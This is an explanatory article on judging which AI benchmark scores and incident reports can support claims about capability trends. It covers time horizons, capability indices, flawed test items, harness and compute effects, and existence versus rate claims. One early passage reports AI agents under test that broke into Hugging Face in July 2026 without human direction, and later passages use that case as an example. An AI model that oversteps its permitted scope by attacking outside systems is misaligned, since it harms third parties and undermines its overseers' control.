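# Criteria for deciding which benchmark results and incident reports can be used to track AI capabilities over time

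## What a claim about AI progress requires of its data

People who follow progress in artificial intelligence (AI) rely mostly on benchmark results and incident reports. Benchmark results are the scores AI systems get on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Incident reports describe specific events in which an AI system helped cause harm or near harm. Researchers, investors and legislators use both to argue that AI is advancing quickly, slowly, or faster than it did last year.

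A spreadsheet can fit a line to as few as five dated scores and extend it to 2030. It is harder to know whether the slope describes the AI systems or comes from changes in the tests, in the people running them, or in the choice of results to publish. A record is admissible if it is good enough to serve as evidence for a stated claim. Admissibility depends on the claim because the same score or report can be good evidence for one claim and worthless for another.

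### Two kinds of record

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) provides a plain example of a benchmark result. Researchers at METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested models released between 2019 and 2025 on 170 tasks. A person needs three seconds for one of the easiest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, and about eight hours for one of the harder ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies. The most recent models completed about half of the tasks, and the earlier ones far fewer.

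One incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its models and the AI agents under test (models that software allows to act over many steps) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR (2026) counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack. In *Research acceleration* (2026), an update on how much AI speeds up the company's research, OpenAI mentions that its researchers' safety work grew markedly after the response to the incident.

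METR can give next year's model the same benchmark tasks, but nobody can repeat the events of July 2026. Most of the differences in how to treat benchmark results and incident reports follow from this.

### Percentage scores, time horizons and capability indices

A percentage score is the share of tasks that a system completes. For example, OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks worth two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. This result is self-reported, meaning that the organisation that built the system also measured it and published the figure. Percentages are easy to compute, but they don't distinguish between models at either end of the scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that bad and terrible models both score 0%, and good and superb models both score 100%. Models improve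 so fast that their scores spend little time between these extremes, where percentages are useful for comparison.

METR's way round this is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, falling back on expert estimates where it has no usable human times. It runs the model on each task several times, about eight in the original paper. Then it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks towards certain failure on very long ones:

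P(success) = σ(β × (log H − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and zero into one half. When t equals H, the bracket is zero, so the model has a 50% chance of success. H is therefore the 50% time horizon. For GPT-4, it is about 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two Berkeley statisticians.

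The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate p. METR (2026), in a March note on modelling assumptions, calculates it as H × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). For example, if H were 60 minutes and β were 1, the 80% horizon would be 60 × 1/4, or 15 minutes. In the real data, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so a time horizon means very little without its success rate.

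The hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a task takes humans, not, as readers often assume, the time an AI can work alone. The AI usually finishes much sooner. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. According to METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

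The numbers are also rough. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at around 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

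A capability index takes a different route and gives each model one score, estimated statistically from its results on many benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a prominent one, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its core is another logistic curve:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all of these together from the table of known scores, so it can place two models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, the range in which a score is informative.

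Epoch AI sets its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It calls a value on this scale "an abstract number", which has to be converted back into benchmark scores to be interpreted. A model that moves from 145 to 150 should improve from 49% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems, but from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that Epoch AI rates as equally difficult overall. The method also assumes that one number can summarize what a model can do, an assumption that Ho and colleagues themselves call over-simplified.

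### How a score can rise while ability stays the same

All these measures start from successes and failures under particular conditions. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes down what goes into a single result. In simplified form:

score = h(ability; test version, protocol, budget, grader) + error

The function h is whatever process turns these ingredients into a score. Protocol here means the prompts and the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Budget is the computing, time or attempts that the tester allows. The grader is the program, person or other AI model that decides whether an answer is right. The broader term "test protocol" covers all three and anything else, apart from the model and the tasks, that affects a score.

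Costa calls the equation an accounting identity and does not try to fit it to data. It is useful as a reminder that a change on the left side can come from any term on the right.

An invented case makes this concrete. A test has 100 programming tasks. A certain model always solves 30 of them, solves another 40 half of the time, and never solves the other 30. In January a tester allows one attempt per task, and the model can expect 30 + 20, or 50%. In June another tester allows the same model three attempts and counts a task as solved if any attempt works. On a half-the-time task, the chance of at least one success in three independent attempts is 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%. The 40 uncertain tasks now bring in 35 points instead of 20, and the expected score is 65%. The model is the same file on the same disk. Put the two scores on a chart against their dates, though, and there is a gain of 15 points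 in five months. (A stricter grader in June could just as easily have hidden a real improvement.)

Such discrepancies are fairly common. Epoch AI ran one model 16 times on a benchmark and got a mean score of 0.55 ± 0.03, which differed from scores published elsewhere. It suspects the evaluation settings, but could not identify the cause because testers often do not report their prompts or their temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are. A change in analysis can also alter results. In March 2026, METR discovered that it had mistakenly included a penalty term in its curve-fitting, and removing the term changed the published horizons of models that had not changed. METR also had to re-estimate 14 models that January, when it moved to a larger set of tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error (METR, 2026).

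### The audit behind the equation

Costa arrived at the equation after a failed project. He had set out to forecast AI milestones from public data, and concluded that the data could not support the forecast without strong extra assumptions. The paper is therefore an audit of the evidence. Costa froze the record on 12 August 2026 and assembled 62 selected systems, 27 of them closed and 35 open-weight (meaning that anyone can download the trained model). Around these he logged 144 dated events: 62 releases, 62 benchmark results, and 20 others such as corrections, changes of method and findings that test answers had leaked. The audit puts five questions to this record:

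1. Does the claim state what ability it concerns, and in which population?
2. Do enough systems have data on both the supposed cause and the outcome?
3. Has someone linked the versions of a benchmark, or merely strung them together?
4. Does the record include the protocol and the resources used?
5. Does the stated uncertainty allow for results that share a source, and for missing replications?

A forecaster who wants to predict capability from training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, needs systems with both a compute estimate and a capability measurement. Of the 62 systems in the sample, 43 have compute estimates and 26 have METR time horizons. Only seven have both, because developers of closed systems mostly do not disclose compute and METR had measured none of the open-weight systems.

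Costa's paper is a single-author preprint, and he describes its record as "an audit sample, not a census". He picked systems partly for their usefulness to his original analysis, and lists four that he knows he left out. The fraction of seven out of 62 therefore describes only his sample. He also used only public evidence, so the companies may know much more about their own progress than outsiders can work out. The equation and the five questions are more durable than the fraction because they do not depend on the sample.

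### Existence claims and rate claims

An existence claim is that some system did a certain thing by a certain date. A rate claim is that something happens with a certain frequency, or that a quantity changes at a certain speed. People often shift from one kind of claim to the other, usually without noticing.

One well-documented event can be enough to prove that an AI capability exists. If the logs show that AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and that no person directed them to, then AI agents were capable of such a break-in by July 2026. Benchmarks can provide the same kind of proof. Kwa and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 completed several tasks that take people more than four hours. Those results would stand even if their estimate of o3's time horizon, 110 minutes, were wrong by a factor of two.

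However, the date in an existence claim is only the latest possible date for when the capability first appeared, because some system may have done the same thing earlier, unobserved. METR warns readers not to treat its measurements as a complete record of the most capable models, since it skips some releases and takes weeks to evaluate others. A model's absence from METR's results therefore doesn't show that it lacked the capability.

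The break-in alone cannot establish a rate, however good its logs are. Showing that such events are becoming more frequent requires a count from an earlier period, made under the same definition and with the same diligence, and the exposure, which is the number of opportunities for the harm to occur. Suppose (the figures are invented) that agents cause one break-in in 1,000 test runs in one year and three in 10,000 the next. Newspaper readers would see only that the count had tripled, although the rate had fallen from 1 to 0.3 per 1,000 runs.

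Claims about how fast AI abilities are improving have their own data requirements, and METR's study of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a good test case. METR reviewed the company's internal data between August and October 2026 and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a main piece of evidence, a plot of test scores that becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's own index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and says METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

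No single score from Anthropic could have shown that AI progress accelerated. That claim requires comparing two growth rates on the same scale, so a flaw in either rate weakens it. METR cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. Adding unreleased models also changed the estimate, which was 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can examine the conclusion much better than the reasons for it.

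A claim about rate is in one respect easier to support than a claim about level, because an error that affects every model alike does not change the rate. If METR's human task times were all double the true values, every model's time horizon would be doubled too, but the doubling time would be the same. This is why Kwa and colleagues trust their trend, a doubling every 207 days from 2019 to 2025, more than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a little-read forum post by ErnestScribbler (2026), similarly found that doubling times changed by less than 10% across the variations tested, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

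Errors that grow or shrink along the series are the most dangerous. Most of METR's longer tasks lack human timings, and the January note acknowledges that consistently misjudging their length could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The scale may also be uneven, so equal steps on the chart need not be equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian find that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

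A claim about the rate of AI progress must also name the quantity that is changing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam argues that the time horizon for real research work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He attributes the difference to benchmarks favouring clean, automatically checkable tasks. Both trends could be accurate, one for test tasks and the other for messier work, in which case AI progress would have no single rate.

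### The rules

There appears to be no single agreed standard for deciding which records qualify. Costa's questions cover much of the benchmark side, and counts of incidents need some further rules. The following list is a synthesis of the two:

- Define the ability that a test measures, and check that its questions are sound.
- Keep the test conditions fixed, and keep leaked answers and cheating out of the scores.
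- Gather a long enough series, with enough models and tasks, to tell a trend from noise.
- Link the scores when a test is revised or replaced, before joining them in one line.
- Record results and events when they happen.
- Decide what counts as one incident before counting.
- Find the exposure before turning a count into a rate.
- Have outsiders verify a result, and have others repeat it independently.

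## Defining what a benchmark measures and checking its questions

A benchmark score only counts the answers that a grader accepted. Before anyone treats it as evidence of an ability such as reasoning or programming, the benchmark's builders should state which ability they meant to test, which population of tasks they drew the questions from, how they marked the answers, and how well people do on the same questions. They should also check the questions for flaws, because a surprising number have them.

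### From an ability to a score

GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems from 2021, meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer short word problems, and the scoring rule counts an answer only if it exactly matches the reference answer. Social scientists call the ability a test is meant to measure its construct. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) defines a construct as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the construct.

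Solving a GSM8K problem takes reading and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily reflect poor reasoning. The benchmark's creators gave their own model a calculator to reduce arithmetic errors. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use GSM8K as a worked example and judge it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they want a clearer argument before the results are used as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

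When a benchmark defines an ability vaguely, its score can rise even though that ability has not improved. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that finds test questions relevant to a given use. The tool found far fewer questions for programming in Go, another programming language, than for programming in Python. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a "programming" benchmark has 90 Python tasks and 10 Go tasks, and a company trains its next model heavily on Python. The success rate rises from 50% to 80% on Python but stays at 20% on Go, so the benchmark score rises from 47% to 74%. The new model is better at Python, but a chart labelled "programming" would mislead anyone who writes Go.

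Borrowed questions can also make a benchmark a poor measure of the skill it is meant to test. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that AIME scores would therefore not predict how well language models handle larger numbers, which they struggle with. About a fifth of the benchmarks in their review require answers in a structured format, and a model that knows the answer can still get the format wrong. A later model that handles the format better will score higher even if it knows nothing new.

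Even careful builders find it hard to define the population of tasks a benchmark is meant to represent. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid criteria for selecting them.

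### Reviews of existing benchmarks

Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *BetterBench*, made an early attempt to turn good practice into a scoring system for benchmarks. They drew up criteria for each stage of a benchmark's life by reading the literature on benchmarks in AI and other fields, including transistor hardware and bioinformatics, and interviewing more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. They kept the criteria that a benchmark's builders control and that they and their interviewees agreed on, and set aside those that depend on context or that outsiders can't easily check. Three of them then scored the same benchmark separately to find ambiguous wording in the criteria, and the final list had 46.

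Reuel and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks, 16 for large general-purpose models and eight for other kinds of AI, with at least two of the researchers scoring each one. They gave 0, 5, 10 or 15 points on each criterion and considered an average of 10 reasonably good. The benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation, 9.6 for maintenance and only 6.2 for implementation. MMLU, a knowledge test that developers cited in almost every model announcement at the time, had the lowest overall score, 5.5. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scored 11.0. Companies reported results on the two side by side without mentioning the difference in quality.

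For 14 of the 24 benchmarks, the builders neither ran the same model more than once nor reported any uncertainty, so readers could not tell a real difference between models from noise. Most also lacked a script for reproducing the published results.

*BetterBench* includes a checklist of the criteria for builders to fill in, with a justification for each answer. The items that matter most here are:

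- a definition of the tested ability;
- an explanation of how that ability translates into the tasks;
- guidance on how to interpret the score, and how not to;
- the scores that people get, and the score from random guessing.

Reuel and colleagues call the checklist a minimum standard, and it is a fairly low one. All criteria carry equal weight, so naming a contact person earns as many points as defining the ability being tested. A benchmark whose builders name the ability but never define it still gets 10 out of 15 on that criterion. Reuel and colleagues also leave construct validity to experts in each field. A high checklist score is therefore useful because it shows that the builders documented their work, but the benchmark could still measure the wrong thing.

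A 2025 review by Bean and colleagues examined the construct validity of language-model benchmarks. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for such benchmarks and used an AI model to discard unsuitable ones. A team of 29 experts then examined the remaining 445. The builders defined the ability they were measuring in 78.2% of cases, but almost half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, means different things to different people. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, even though the reviewers counted builders who merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

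These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers examined the same paper in 46 cases, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The sample also stops in 2024 and covers only conference papers, so it leaves out many of the tests that companies now build and publish themselves. Still, better agreement between reviewers is very unlikely to raise the 16% figure above half.

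### Checking one benchmark against others

Researchers can test a construct by comparing models' scores across benchmarks, rather than trusting its definition. If two benchmarks measure the same ability, models that do well on one should do well on the other (convergent validity). Scores should correlate less between benchmarks that measure different abilities (discriminant validity).

Diddee and colleagues found that two tests meant to measure the same knowledge ranked some models very differently. They tested models' knowledge of Hinduism with multiple-choice questions, then had them complete relevant passages from another benchmark. Some of the top models on the multiple-choice questions ranked near the bottom on the passages. At least one of these tests must be measuring something besides knowledge of Hinduism, perhaps skill with the format.

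Discriminant validity is harder to establish for AI because newer models tend to be better at everything. Scores for two unrelated abilities will rise together over time and look as if they measure one thing.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined this problem for "economic" benchmarks, which are supposed to represent paid professional work or the use of software tools over many steps. One example is GDPval, in which models do tasks written by professionals. Zhu used data from 6 July 2026 from the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests all models with the same software. The data covered 12 benchmarks, four of them economic. The main tests used the 96 model configurations that had a score on all 12, counting the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two configurations. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average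 correlation of 0.79.

Zhu first used factor analysis, which looks for hidden variables, or factors, that could explain why scores rise and fall together. Under a rule fixed before the analysis, the data supported only one factor, so the economic benchmarks had no factor of their own. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variation. A model's release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in this factor.

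In a second test, Zhu hid the scores on one economic benchmark and predicted them from the other 11, using either a simple average or the three factors. The average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores and the factors explained 81%, a small but statistically clear improvement.

This does not prove that economic benchmarks measure a separate ability, because the factors also improved the predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more. The advantage also reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, although these fitted the data worse. These results suggest that the leaderboard as a whole contains somewhat more information than one number can capture, but that nothing sets the economic benchmarks apart.

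A rising GDPval score is evidence that models are improving, but only weak evidence that they are improving at paid work in particular, because nearly every other score rises with it. To support the narrower claim, someone would have to show that GDPval scores rise by more than general progress predicts, or that they predict performance in real jobs. Zhu acknowledges that comparisons within a leaderboard can't settle the question about real jobs.

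### When the questions are wrong

A well-defined benchmark can still have bad questions. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model gets the project's code and a description of the problem, and has to write a change that fixes the problem. The change passes if it satisfies hidden tests, which come from the fix that the project's programmers adopted. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by filtering an older one, with three experts reviewing each of 1,699 problems.

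OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes what the experts missed. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests were so strict that they rejected working solutions. One set of tests required a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. One description mentioned a single bug in a mathematical function, but the hidden tests checked the fixes for three.

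The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI picked because a model often failed them, though people often quote it as if it covered the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. The true share could be higher, since the audit did not cover the other 362. Auditing only the failures will also mostly miss tests that are too lenient, because bad solutions pass them and the problems look solved.

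Faulty questions put a cap on the score. Suppose that a test has wrong answer keys for 20% of its questions, and that a right answer to one of these always loses the mark. A model that really answers a share p of all questions correctly will then score p × 0.8. Four successive models might look like this:

| Model | Really correct | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% |
| B | 75% | 60% |
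| C | 90% | 72% |
| D | 99% | 79.2% |

Between C and D, the real error rate falls from 10% to 1%, a tenfold improvement, but the published error rate falls only from 28% to 20.8%. On a chart, published scores seem to level off just below 80%, even though the models have nearly mastered the subject.

The distortion is greater for methods that fit logistic curves, as capability indices do, because these methods work with the odds (successes divided by failures). From C to D, the real odds rise elevenfold, from 9 to 99, but the published odds rise only about 1.5-fold. The effect is small for weak models. If two of them really score 10% and 20%, the real odds rise 2.25-fold and the published odds 2.19-fold. Wrong answer keys therefore flatten a trend mainly at the top, which looks the same as a real slowdown.

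If all 82 faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified were impossible, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. In the six months before the audit, the best published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. A forecaster could have mistaken this small gain for slowing progress in AI coding, when the benchmark had little room left for higher scores. The 83.6% cap isn't rigid, because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, in at least one case by using release notes it had apparently seen in training. A score above 83.6% would therefore be as much a reason to suspect that the model had seen relevant material in training as to credit its coding ability.

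OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks are broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its coding index in mid-June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

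Models can pass broken tasks, so the share of broken tasks doesn't set a simple cap on scores. A model that scores 80.3% fails about 144 of the 731 tasks. If 200 to 249 tasks are broken, it must have passed at least 56 to 105 of them. Some of those passes may come from lucky guesses at hidden requirements or from memory of the original fix. Others come from lenient tests, which accept incomplete work. The engineers judged leniency to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Because strict tests lower scores and lenient tests raise them, adding 30 points to a published score wouldn't correct it.

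Lenient tests may also explain why another audit found a lower rate. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, checked the whole benchmark and found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That range excludes tasks with lenient tests, which are too easy to solve. Without those tasks, OpenAI's two counts come to about 23% and 25%, close to the top of the range.

OpenAI hopes that experienced developers will write new benchmarks specially for AI. That should help, but questions written by experts can still contain errors. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI that includes research-level mathematics. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure was 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*,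 and Epoch AI addressed the errors in an update on 12 June. Of 350 problems, it corrected 135 and removed 12, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru.

According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of posts about AI, scores rose across the board after the update, while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. If that is right, the old version was still usable for comparing models' mathematical ability, but much less reliable for measuring how good any of them was. Scores from before and after the correction also can't be tracked as a single series without an adjustment.

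In its January revision, METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on.

Checking questions properly takes a lot of work. The audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems took more than 800 expert reviews. AI models are reducing this work, as the FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro reviews show, so builders of new benchmarks now have less excuse for skipping the checks.

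### Who the humans were

Claims that AI has reached "human level" on a benchmark depend on a human baseline, which is how well people do on the same questions. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a comparison to one. A baseline depends on who took the test, what tools they had and how much time they were given.

A claim that a model has reached "human level" on a benchmark is meaningful only if the builders say which human baseline they used. On a hypothetical contract law benchmark, law students with ten minutes per question and no books might average 60%, while practising lawyers with an hour and a legal database average 90%. Either group would be a valid baseline, but a model that improved from 55% to 75% in a year would have overtaken the students and still be well behind the lawyers.

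Time horizons depend on human baselines even more, because they are measured in human working time. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 relied on estimates. In the previous set, six of 14 such tasks had measured times, so the measured share fell from 43% to 16% as METR added the long tasks it needed to test stronger models.

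The larger set also made the results look more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval dropped from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times. METR calculates these intervals by resampling its tasks and test runs, so they reflect how much the result depends on which tasks were chosen and on luck. They would not widen if the estimators consistently judged long tasks to be shorter or longer than they are.

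Measured times can mislead as well, because METR averages only the successful attempts. If two of four programmers finish a task in four hours and the other two give up after ten, METR records the task as four hours of work. People probably give up more often on long tasks, so this bias would grow with task length and make the newest models' horizons look shorter than they are. METR could reduce it by publishing the failure rate and the time spent on failed attempts next to each task's length.

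## Fixing test conditions and excluding leaked answers and cheating

Two scores are comparable only if the questions are sound, the testers gave both models similar conditions, and the models scored points by using the ability being tested rather than answers they had already seen or found during the test. AI agents have made the last two requirements harder to meet. They work for hours, run programs and search the web, so they have many more ways to reach a score than a model that picks one of four options.

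### What to record with each score

The terms in Costa's equation translate into a list of conditions. Anyone who wants to reuse a score later needs to know:

- the model version, including whether it was the public release or an earlier copy;
- the harness and the prompts;
- the tools, such as a code interpreter or web search;
- the budget, in money, hours or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write);
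- the number of attempts, and whether the model found out between attempts if its answer was right;
- the effort setting, which on many recent models controls how much they reason before answering;
- the grader and, if the grader is an AI model, which one.

Small differences on this list can matter a lot. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, two successive versions of its Mythos Preview model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. A chart that labels both versions "Mythos Preview" would hide the difference. Costa cites research in which the same answers got different scores from different AI judges.

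Effort settings also change results. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems choose research experiments, ran Anthropic's Opus 5 at low, medium and maximum effort. A fourth set-up kept the model working between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Across the four set-ups, scores rose with the number of tokens the model used.

### One harness for every model, or the best one for each

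Testers can either hold conditions constant, so that this year's model gets the same harness and budget as last year's, or give each model the conditions that suit it best. On ARC-AGI-3, these two approaches gave very different results for the same model.

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar two-dimensional games without instructions and compares the number of actions it takes with the number people take. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, gives two scores for the model published on the same day in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard run cost $26,098 and the Provider Adapter run cost $18,817.

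The harnesses differ in what information the model keeps between moves. In the Standard harness, the model keeps the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary.

The headline scores also come from different effort settings. Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort in the Standard harness and 99.9% at high effort in the Provider Adapter, where it scored 98.6% at maximum effort. Effort made a big difference in the Standard harness, where Astra scored only 17.5% at the low setting. In the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

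ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like comparison because every company's models play through the same minimal interface, without provider-specific features. Later models can also still improve on the Standard score, whereas the Provider Adapter score is already at the top of the scale.

The 99.9% result is still good evidence that, by September 2026, Astra could solve almost all of these games with the memory features that OpenAI supplies to its customers. With those features, at maximum effort, it also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

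Many people instead used the 99.9% for a rate claim. The opening summary of OpenAI's launch page presents it as Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score without naming a harness. According to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, the figure spread alongside the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. The apparent gain is 92.1 points, but the gain in the Standard harness alone is 54.9 points, so the other 37.2 come from changing the harness.

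In July, before Astra came out, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticised the official harness for discarding Sol's private reasoning after every action, so that the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth.

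| | Standard harness | Provider's own settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (13.3% on public games) | 38.3% on public games |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The scores in the right-hand column don't form a second trend, because Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games and Astra's 99.9% from a set that ARC Prize keeps mostly secret. Adding a constant for the better harness wouldn't convert old scores accurately either, because the harness raised Sol's score by 25 points and Astra's by about 36 at maximum effort.

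OpenAI recommends that evaluators use its own settings because they match how people use its models in practice. The company benefits from the higher scores these settings produce, but its argument is reasonable. A harness that discards a model's earlier reasoning puts a model trained to build on that reasoning at a disadvantage, so testing every model through the same interface isn't necessarily fair.

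Tests under fixed conditions track how much models improve at working through one particular interface, while tests under the best conditions track how much the whole product improves, including the software around the model (the harness). METR leans towards best conditions. It tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks, picks a suitable harness, which may be the developer's own, and then runs the model six times on each task in a separate test set. ARC Prize now publishes clearly labelled results from both of its harnesses. Publishing both is the best policy where testers have the resources, because readers can choose the series that matches their claim.

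### How much computing the model may use

A fixed budget sounds like the simplest condition to control, but the right size for last year's model can be too small for this year's. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. They used one harness, five benchmarks and far larger budgets than testers usually allow. The average gains from the usual budget to the larger one were:

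| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

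The software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench gained almost nothing from 625 times as many tokens, so its usual budget probably doesn't lower its scores. The two large gains have margins of error of about 10 or 11 points either way, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

Newer models often make better use of a large token budget, so testing with a small one can understate progress. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models mostly stopped improving early, while most of the later ones kept improving as the budget grew. In an invented example, an old model scores 30% with a million tokens and 32% with ten million, while its successor scores 50% and 70%. Progress is 20 points at the small budget and 38 at the large one, so a tester who used only the small budget would see about half of the improvement.

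Allowing extra attempts can instead make progress look slower. McFadyen and colleagues also split a fixed budget among ten separate runs and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. This raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on all five benchmarks newer models tended to gain less than older, weaker ones. This pattern is tentative because it is based on only six models.

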